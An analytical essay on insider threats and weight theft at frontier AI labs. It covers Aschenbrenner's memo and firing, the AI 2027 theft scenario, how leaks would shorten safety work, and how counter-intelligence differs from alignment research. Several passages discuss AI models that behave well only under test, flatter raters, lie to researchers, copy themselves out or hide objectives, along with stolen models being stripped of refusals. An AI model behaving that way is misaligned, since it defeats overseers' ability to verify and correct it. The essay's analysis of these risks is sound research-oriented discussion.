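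OpenAI's changes are less well documented. Besides moving production engineers to security in August, the company put the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux in charge of securing its internal systems, according to the Reuters investigation on NDTV. Three people also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking whether the changes had created a vulnerability. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly.

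After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced on its blog that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". A short, concentrated effort can fix known weaknesses, but much of the protection against insiders comes from permanent and inconvenient rules, such as approvals, restricted access and repeated vetting. Whether OpenAI's employees accept those rules after the sprint will matter more than how many engineers take part in it.

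### Why companies may do less than they promise

Strict security slows a laboratory down. When Anthropic built a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, it spent most of the effort on finding out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and it didn't build the matching physical protections. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company also moved the project's first deadline from 15 May to 30 September to put the staff on ordinary hardening. That was probably the right choice, since a perfect enclave is of little use while the rest of the network has simple flaws, but it also shows how easily more urgent work displaces long-term protection against states.

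As Will DePue said about speed and security, a company that slows down can't count on its rivals to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic also want to sell shares to the public, and Reuters notes that extra security could complicate those plans.

Apart from competition, a company also has reason to spend too little on security if it bears only part of the damage from a theft. The rest falls on people who have no say in its budget. As an invented example, suppose a security programme costs $300 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the programme saves it an average of $100 million a year, so it looks like a bad investment. If the total loss, including the harm to national security and to the victims of misuse, would be $20 billion, the programme saves an average of $1 billion a year and is well worth the money.

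Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to help pay for security that companies can't justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked partnerships between governments and laboratories sixth in importance, and put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first. Public money would help with the cost, but the delay would remain unless every serious competitor had to accept similar rules.

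The companies deny that they neglect security. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI quickly found the recorder in its conference room, which suggests that it can detect a hidden device, but not that it would notice a spy who only reads code they are allowed to open.

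Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The policy requires a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Those reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text. This is better than a company assessing itself, but the reviewers still judge a document, which can describe a control that staff routinely bypass.

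Secrecy about these controls is partly justified, because details of how a laboratory monitors its employees would help a spy avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies give this information to regulators in a confidential annex. The annex would include how many people have each kind of access, how many can use models without safety filters, how many employees the company flagged, and the results of tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service. A regulator with these figures from every laboratory could see, for example, if one let 40 people copy its weights and another let 400, which customers and rivals cannot find out today.

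## How would a leak to a foreign state affect alignment work?

Alignment researchers usually study a model that their employer controls. If they find a fault, the company can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. A foreign state with a copy of the weights could ignore the fault, and its progress would pressure the company to hurry. Much of the public argument about this goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024.

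### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to the Reuters investigation on NDTV. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had shown the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly found it helpful.

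In April 2023 OpenAI's executives told employees that a hacker had broken into the company's Slack channels that year, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article republished by The Star.

Aschenbrenner says he shared the memo with some board members because of a major security incident a few weeks after he wrote it. He then received a formal warning, and he says someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

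OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner the following spring. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that he was dismissed over an alleged leak but could not say what had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending the document to three outside researchers for feedback. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

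He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because it had already warned him over the security memo. OpenAI denies this. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

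The two accounts of the memo's role can't both be right, and outsiders can't judge how sensitive the brainstorming document was without seeing it. Aschenbrenner says he gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement. He then started an investment firm that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously. Fortune (2025) reports that critics consider him more hype than insight, while investors credit him with unusual foresight.

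### The argument of his 2024 essay

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner treated AGI by 2027 as a real possibility. In the essay on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that techniques needed protection sooner than weights. He wrote that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without the techniques used to build it, and that securing weights would really matter only once labs had AGI. But in his view labs were already discovering the techniques they would use to build AGI, and a thief could keep using them.

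He most feared the theft of a model that could do the work of AI researchers. A state that had been far behind could use it to automate its own research, and the American developer would have to rush as well. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps six extra months of alignment research at the critical time, but that a lead of one to two months would leave no margin.

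Aschenbrenner estimated that the secret techniques were equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. His baseline was that techniques improve by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of secret progress. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A nine-month lead would be equivalent to only 2.4 times as much computing power. Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs to add to the baseline, but the higher figures still depend on a long lead.

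The essay also predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether the leaks happened. Leaks could explain an American lead of under a year, but so could Chinese researchers being better than Aschenbrenner thought.

Aschenbrenner's historical example of how much a single secret can matter is more persuasive. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can control a nuclear reaction. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to check against, helped steer the German programme towards heavy water, which was harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb, though the programme also had far fewer resources than the American one.

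### What happens to the safeguards?

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This is the hardest to dispute of the arguments that a leak undoes alignment work. Anthropic similarly thinks that open-weight models from any country may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones.

But refusing dangerous requests is only part of alignment. A state that stole a model would still want it to follow instructions and report its results honestly. It would mainly want to change whom the model obeys. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, a Chinese company retrains a stolen American model and plans to release it under a new name. Retraining could damage behaviour that the original developer had tested, and the thieves would lack the researchers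 who knew where the model was fragile. They would need to repeat the safety tests to detect such damage, but might choose not to.

Someone who receives only insights has no safeguards to remove, because they train their own model. They might even build a safer model if the stolen material included alignment techniques. A developer that worries about badly aligned models in other countries has reason to publish such techniques. But these techniques often make a model more useful too. Aschenbrenner told Patel that in an early OpenAI paper, human-feedback training improved people's ratings of a model about as much as making it 100 times larger.

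### A nine-month lead, before and after a leak

Suppose an American developer has just finished a model that a Chinese rival would need nine months to match. The developer plans to spend half of that time, four and a half months, on safety research before it trains anything more capable, and to keep the other half in reserve.

Suppose also that six months of the lead come from better techniques and three from more chips. If an insider passes on all the techniques, the rival will catch up in three months, and half of that is a month and a half.

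If the insider passes on the weights instead, the rival can run the model once it is set up, which might take a month. The rival still doesn't know how to train such a model, so its own research stays nine months behind unless the stolen model speeds it up. If the model doubles the pace of that research from the second month, the rival needs four more months to do the remaining eight months of work, and catches up after five months in total.

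| What leaks | The rival can run a model this good after | The rival can train one itself after | Half of the training lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Insights | 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Weights that don't speed up the rival's research | 1 month | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Weights that double the pace of its research | 1 month | 5 months | 2.5 months |

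Whether a leak of weights or a leak of insights does more harm depends on what the safety work is for. If the current model is dangerous, for instance because it can help people design weapons, the developer wants to finish the safety work before anyone else can run the model. In that case, stolen weights cut the time for that work from four and a half months to about two weeks. If the developer is more worried about the next model, a leak of insights does more harm.

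These figures assume that the developer knows about the leak and changes its plans. If it doesn't notice that its techniques have leaked, it will continue with its planned four and a half months of safety work. The rival will catch up after three months and, at the same pace, will be six weeks ahead when that work ends.

The split between techniques and chips is invented, and people in the industry disagree about it. Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets would matter much more than export controls on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If Chhabra is right, a leak of insights would harm the developer less than the table suggests.

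A lead also helps alignment only if the company uses it for alignment work. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI recruited people to its superalignment team by promising 20% of its computing power for long-term safety research, then broke the promise because something else was always more urgent. A company like that might use a nine-month lead to release more products.

Still, a theft could shorten safety work even at a company that intended to do it. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model depends on clear evidence that the company is well ahead. That condition would no longer hold if a rival stole the model.

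### Would a slowdown still make sense?

A rival that stole an American AI model could keep working on it while the United States slowed down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Jacob Coxon, who thinks Chinese spies are very likely already inside OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that theft could erase any American lead, NDTV reports.

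This is a good argument against a long slowdown by one country alone. It is weaker against a short one, because the rival would still need chips and know-how to build a better model. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and stealing a model wouldn't change that.

The effect on an agreement to pause between the two countries is less clear. Agreeing might be easier if both have the same model, since neither would have to fear that the other would use the pause to catch up. But checking compliance would be harder, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, whereas a stolen copy can do a good deal of research on fewer chips, which are easier to hide. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. These would matter more after a theft, since the United States could no longer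 rely on being ahead.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies have been passing on OpenBrain's techniques for years, but its weights are harder to steal. China's intelligence services expect to succeed perhaps only once, so the country's leaders have to decide which model to try to steal.

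In the AI 2027 scenario, China chooses in February 2027 to steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. An employee with high-level access helps, and may be acting willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. A monitoring system detects the transfer, but the weights are already on their way to China. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has isolated its main computing site. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the White House adds soldiers and intelligence officers to OpenBrain's security team.

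By April, OpenBrain's safety researchers can't tell whether the next model, Agent-3, has become more honest or just better at lying, but the company continues anyway.

AI 2027 describes how a theft could lead to a more dangerous race, but it can't show how likely this is. OpenBrain, the fictional company in the scenario, was already racing before the theft, so the story doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of ordinary competition. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, but the players don't bear the consequences of an attack on another country.

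The assumptions about spies are also high. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, assumes that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company know its most important secrets and that 0.5% of them, or five people, are compromised, rising to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% rate is eleven times the rate needed for a 90% chance of at least one spy in a company of 5,000. Dean based it roughly on the share of spies among the most important people in the American atomic bomb project. He also polled security professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues.

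### Would a rival catch up anyway?

Some people doubt that a leak would change much, because rivals are close behind and have other ways to catch up. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. A state that can already build or download a model a few months behind the best one would gain only those few months by stealing the best one.

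This is largely true for a model already on sale. But in the example above, those few months were all the time the developer had for safety. A lead of a few months will also matter more if models take over much of AI research, because the leader's model would then speed up work on its successor. Public comparisons could also understate what a thief would gain, because an insider may have access to unreleased models. But Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good systems that they keep private, in which case the comparisons could overstate the gain.

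Distillation is another way to catch up without a spy. On 8 September 2026, American law-enforcement and intelligence officials accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models "at an industrial scale", according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026). The targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now develops Grok. The officials thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

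Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models a year earlier, as Chhabra told the Senate. If the accusation is correct, the ban didn't keep them out. Vetting employees doesn't prevent distillation. But a company has to query a model to distill it, so it can't copy one that the developer uses only internally. The model's answers also reveal little about how the developer trained it. Distillation therefore makes insider controls less valuable for publicly sold products, but not for unreleased models and training methods.

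### Security against outside safety research

Strict security also hinders alignment research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it might slow safety work more than other research. Much safety work consists of experimenting on the most capable model available, and approvals, output limits and compartmentalisation all make that harder. The post still considers strict security worth the delay.

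Whether security rules that slow development help alignment depends on how likely a leak would be without them. Aschenbrenner used a slowdown of 10% as an illustration. Over a year, that would shorten the nine-month lead of the developer in the example by 1.2 months, leaving 3.9 months for safety instead of 4.5. If the rules also made safety research 30% less productive, those 3.9 months would achieve as much as 2.7 months without the rules, which is still more than the 1.5 months left after a leak of insights. Even if the rules stopped every leak, they would then help alignment only if the chance of a leak without them was above 59%. If safety research lost no productivity, the threshold would be 20%.

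The percentages are invented, but they suggest that a laboratory should try hard to keep security measures from slowing its safety researchers. For example, it could approve their experiments first or reserve computing time for them inside the secure systems.

Independent researchers have a bigger problem, because they depend on what the company is willing to share. Aschenbrenner called for much stricter secrecy, yet OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had asked three outsiders for comments on a safety document. He says this was normal at the company at the time. A laboratory could ban such exchanges and lose outside criticism, or allow them freely and give spies a convenient excuse. It could also let staff discuss with outsiders how to test a model for deception but not how the company trained it, though many documents would contain some of both.

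Embedding evaluators in the company would let outsiders see more without the company sending documents out. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. But each embedded evaluator is another insider who could leak. If one person in 1,000 is compromised, as in the earlier examples, adding 20 evaluators to the 50 employees who work directly with the weights raises the chance that at least one of them is compromised from 4.9% to 6.8%.

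Most evaluators could do their work without direct access to the weights. Know-how is harder to keep from them, because judging the safety of a whole company requires looking into many projects, which compartmentation is meant to prevent. An evaluator who worked at several laboratories would be an especially attractive recruit for a foreign state. But an independent person inside the company may notice that staff are bypassing a control, which managers might prefer not to report. The added risk seems acceptable if evaluators go through the same vetting as employees with similar access.

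### Could better security make the race worse?

Jordan argues in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* that better security might encourage a race to build AGI. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain an advantage by training one, so few would invest much in it. But if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else.

The past few years are evidence against the first half of this argument. AI companies have invested enormous sums while their own employees complained that the secrets were easy to steal. The risk of theft evidently doesn't discourage them much, because they can earn money from customers even if someone in another country has a copy of their models.

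Concentrated power is a more serious danger. Aschenbrenner believes that only the government can protect AGI from a determined state, and that researchers would have to accept constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, notes that a congressional commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Such a project would put the most capable models under the control of a few officials and executives, and its secrecy would make any abuse by them harder to discover.

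However, a leak to a foreign state would give this power to only one more government, which would have its own reasons for secrecy. In *AI 2027* the theft also brings the military into OpenBrain, so poor security increases state control. A laboratory can avoid some of this danger by adopting strict controls before a crisis, while outsiders still have time to argue about who should supervise those controls. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that stopping weaker thieves helps even if the strongest can still get in, because a major power that stole a model would probably try to keep it from terrorists.

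### What if the model is misaligned in its owner's hands?

Perfect security wouldn't make a model safe. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers can't verify Agent-3's goals, and they would have the same problem if China had never stolen anything. A laboratory that spent its whole safety budget on security could still be deceived by the model it was protecting.

Some of the controls against insiders also help contain the model. A limit on outgoing data makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers, and Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against a system that its developers can't control. Security also preserves the developer's ability to correct a mistake. Researchers may discover only after months of use that a model behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere. The company can shut down every copy that day if they are all on its own machines,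 but if a foreign state has one, the company can only warn its own government and hope that the foreign state believes the warning.

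## Why is preventing leaks a different skill from technical alignment?

Skill at preventing leaks is little help with technical alignment, and vice versa. Laboratories recruit for the two in different places, though both protect the public from the same dangerous model.

### Former spies and machine-learning researchers

Counter-intelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, is a new kind of job at AI companies. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, counted nine such hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 between January and mid-November 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) also reports that the count at OpenAI rose from nine to 22 in a year and that Nvidia had 16 in 2026.

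Some of these may be vacancies. Ma describes them as hires, but Reuters, which compiled the figures from Revelio's data, refers only to roles that companies have posted in its story, republished as The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Either way, Anthropic is looking for far more of these people than it was two years ago. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that there aren't enough experienced people to meet the demand.

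The laboratories have also brought in former senior officials. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency, sits on its board. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

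Job advertisements give a better idea of the daily work than the famous names do. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* post requires a degree in criminal justice or cybersecurity, or equivalent experience, and at least eight years of investigations in a field such as counter-intelligence or forensics. Applicants also need an American security clearance, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for only three years' experience from an insider-risk investigator, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The newer job is more senior, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI has raised its standards for everyone.

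OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is a more technical job. The engineer writes the rules that detect suspicious activity, automates investigations and gives evidence to the HR and legal departments. Applicants need five years in a similar role and knowledge of operating systems, cloud computing and how thieves get data out, but they don't need to have trained an AI model.

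At Anthropic, an insider-risk investigator checks alerts, interviews employees and watches for outsiders who target them. Huxiu reports that the company also wants a threat-intelligence engineer who can demonstrate deep knowledge of a particular state-sponsored or criminal hacking group.

Anthropic's advertisements for alignment researchers have had little in common with these. The company has asked for experience in software or machine-learning research and some familiarity with AI safety. One sample project was to train a language model to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques. The main skill both kinds of applicant need is programming.

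### How the two kinds of work differ

| | Preventing leaks | Technical alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Employees, suppliers and the systems they use | A model's goals and behaviour |
| Opponent | A person or intelligence service that wants the secrets | Usually none, but possibly a model that behaves well only in tests |
| Evidence | Logs, devices, interviews and tips | Experiments on the model, its answers and its internal calculations |
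| Training | Investigation, intelligence work and computer security | Machine learning and experimental research |
| Success | Secrets stay inside, at a cost that staff can tolerate | The model does what its developers intend, even in situations they never tested |
| Failure | Someone else has the weights or the know-how, and the laboratory may not know it | The model acts against its developers' intentions, perhaps after passing every test |

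Preventing leaks means defending against spies, who adapt to the defences. If a laboratory limits outgoing data, an intelligence service can look for an employee who can memorise important details instead. Most alignment failures involve no such opponent. A model that learns from people's ratings may start to flatter them because flattery raised its ratings. The exception that worries many researchers is a model that has learned to behave well when it recognises a test. They would have to study such a model knowing that it might be deceiving them.

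Alignment researchers can use methods on a model that an investigator may not use on a colleague. They can lie to the model, offer it the same temptation thousands of times, read its internal calculations and then go back to an earlier copy. An employee has legal rights, is almost certainly innocent and will remember being accused. A clumsy investigation can drive away a good researcher and make the others less willing to talk, so investigators need tact in interviews as much as skill in reading logs.

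Alignment researchers can also strengthen their evidence by repeating tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials. If it really misbehaved once in 1,000 trials, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. A security team can test its defences by staging thefts, but each one takes skilled people days or weeks. Suppose the team stages 20 and detects them all. If the defences really missed 14% of thefts, the chance of that result would be 0.86²⁰, also about 5%, so the same standard of proof leaves far more room for an undetected weakness.

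Both tests can mislead, because a foreign intelligence service may be cleverer than the people who stage the mock thefts, and a model may behave differently once testing ends.

Success is easier to define for leak prevention than for technical alignment: nobody should have the weights or a secret technique without permission. But a competent spy leaves few traces, so the security team may never find out whether it succeeded.

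Alignment researchers have trouble even defining their goal. Engineers can specify what a missile's guidance system has to do, but AI developers can't write a full specification for a system that will face situations they haven't imagined. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post by a physicist whose former colleagues built such guidance systems, calls it a mistake for people worried about AI catastrophe to work towards a full specification.

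### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is the clearest statement that a laboratory needs skill in both preventing leaks and technical alignment. It lists what an organisation would need in order to build AGI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote it in 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022.

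The first dimension is trustworthy command, meaning the people who control the project and its technology deserve that power. Research closure is the ability to keep results inside the project by default. Strong operational security (opsec) is the ability to stop an intelligence service from stealing them. Yudkowsky also wanted a commitment to the common good, and enough computing power, talent and ideas to stay well ahead of less careful rivals.

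The remaining dimension, alignment mindset, means everyone on the project expects alignment to be very hard and dangerous. At least one person must also be able to invent new safety measures and have the authority to insist on them.

Yudkowsky described several grades of security and of alignment. A token effort at security keeps strangers from wandering through the building. With adequate security, a major government couldn't steal the technology unnoticed without an unusual effort, which is close to RAND's SL4. In a project making a token effort at alignment, managers vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what they want. An adequate project treats alignment as most of the work of building AGI.

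A project could be good at preventing leaks and bad at alignment, or the reverse. A defence contractor that built AGI would have cleared staff, isolated networks and decades of experience with foreign spies, but none of this would help it find out whether a model's good behaviour in tests would last. Members of a university group that built AGI might understand alignment deeply and still send drafts to friends and keep models on their laptops. Their openness might even improve their research, because outsiders would catch their mistakes.

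Security can also conflict with trustworthiness. Yudkowsky doubted that a project should try to get military-grade security, partly because an organisation powerful enough to provide it would be hard to trust with AGI.

Yudkowsky's list is one researcher's judgement, and he didn't test it against the records of real projects. It is more convincing as an argument that strength in one dimension can't make up for weakness in another than as a complete set of requirements. MIRI adopted much the same list in its 2017 strategy and said it knew of no project that met all the conditions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes that strategy in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, and adds that MIRI's greatest need in 2022 was for people who could think of promising new approaches to alignment, who seemed rare. Someone wouldn't gain that ability from eight years of investigating employees.

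### Security mindset and other common ground

The best argument against a sharp division is that skilled people in both fields habitually look at a system and ask how someone could make it fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" for this habit.

Yudkowsky later distinguished the security mindset from ordinary paranoia. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of customers' passwords, and adds more protections around it. A programmer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions of the passwords. The computer can still use these to check a password, but a thief can't easily recover the password from them, so customers are much safer even if all the protections around the file fail.

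An egress limit also still helps if vetting and monitoring fail. Correcting a model's bad answers one at a time is the alignment equivalent of adding locks. MIRI's strategy was closer to scrambling the file, because it required developers to understand what each part of an AGI's computation was for, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. No developer understands a frontier model that well today.

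Someone with this habit still needs to know the field. She has to learn how training shapes a model before she can find the weak assumption in a safety technique, and how intelligence services recruit before she can find the weak point in a vetting programme.

Preventing leaks can also hinder alignment work by limiting access to the weights. In an experiment published by Anthropic in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the data may have helped the successful teams more than the weights did. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory that cuts off its safety researchers' access to keep out spies could miss a serious fault in its model.

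Some jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic also combine security and safety work. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* works on a team that handles both attacks on the company's systems and misuse of its models. Its *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* works on a team that investigates product misuse, but the job concerns a danger that safety researchers also study. An effective altruism job board lists Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* under both AI safety and information security.

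These labels are weak evidence, because the work in all three jobs is still investigation. Joint research is better evidence. Gekker and colleagues, who set priorities for AI security, include security specialists and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that organisations should treat AI models with privileged access as possible insider threats, which would make a model's goals a concern for the security team too.

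All this is a good reason for the security and alignment teams to work closely together, but it doesn't justify giving one person both jobs. If a laboratory made its alignment researchers responsible for catching spies, the investigators would be inexperienced and less alignment research would get done.

### Who should be responsible?

If a laboratory leaves the protection of secrets to its research managers, they will know which results a rival would want most, but they will also have deadlines, and every approval they require will delay their own projects. A separate security team has less reason to excuse a shortcut, but it can't judge whether an unusual experiment is worth the risk.

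Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, also oversees product development, according to The Indian Express. He moved production engineers to security, which a security chief might not have had the power to do. But he is also responsible for products that security work delays, so the arrangement works better in an emergency than over the following years.

A more durable division of responsibility would leave each decision to the people who understand it. The security team would control access, run investigations and be able to stop any transfer of weights. The alignment team would judge the model's behaviour and say which safety experiments matter most. If the two disagreed, a senior executive with no responsibility for product launches would decide and give the board written reasons. The decision would be due within a few days, because otherwise the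 security team could block an experiment just by not replying.

This doesn't settle who protects the company from its own executives. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters that "Security teams don't have a veto" over what executives do. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair exposed company secrets, and China denies any espionage.

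Aernout Reijmer used to run security at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. He estimates that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive, because the idea reminds people of James Bond. His figure is a guess, but any security chief who reports to the person at risk faces this problem. A laboratory can let its security chief take warnings about an executive straight to the board. OpenAI's board already has a safety and security committee, with Nakasone as a member, that could receive them. An advisory council like Anthropic's is a weaker substitute unless it has the power to act on the warnings.

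### What an alignment researcher needs to know

Like any colleague, an alignment researcher needs to know which of her results are secret, and to report strangers who take an unusual interest in her work. When a project ends, she should delete her copies and give up the access that came with it. She doesn't need to trace a hacking group or interview a suspect.

She can probably contribute most through how she designs her experiments. Suppose she wants to study how a model represents a lie. As the model reads a text, it produces internal numbers called activations. If it has 100 layers with 16,000 activations each, and each activation takes up two bytes, it produces 3.2 megabytes per token. A million tokens would give her 3.2 terabytes, which is more than the 2.1-terabyte model in the earlier examples, so any egress limit strict enough to keep the model from leaving would also block her data.

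The researcher may not need all the activations. If a program inside the protected system reduced them to one four-byte score per token, a million tokens would produce only four megabytes of data to take out, well within the gigabyte a month that RAND suggests for each approved researcher. Even if she filled all four megabytes with stolen weights, she would have only about one part in 525,000 of the model. A security engineer could tell her how much data may leave, but deciding whether one score per token is enough requires someone who understands the research.

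Sometimes it won't be, and then she should tell the security team that a control is blocking her work. If she finds a way around it instead, a spy may later find the same workaround.

The security team can also learn from safety researchers what their normal work looks like. A safety researcher may ask a model to plan a cyberattack, collect prompts that defeat its filters or train it to deceive. Monitoring software could flag any of this as suspicious. An analyst who has seen the experiment plan can clear the alert in minutes, and is also more likely to notice if the researcher opens unrelated files.

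Written plans and approved channels also protect the researcher. Huxiu, citing foreign press reports, says OpenAI's investigators found disappearing messages between an outside researcher and the three safety researchers the company dismissed in October 2026. All three deny leaking. An honest researcher under investigation might be cleared quickly if there is a record of what she sent, but she can't use deleted messages to clear herself.
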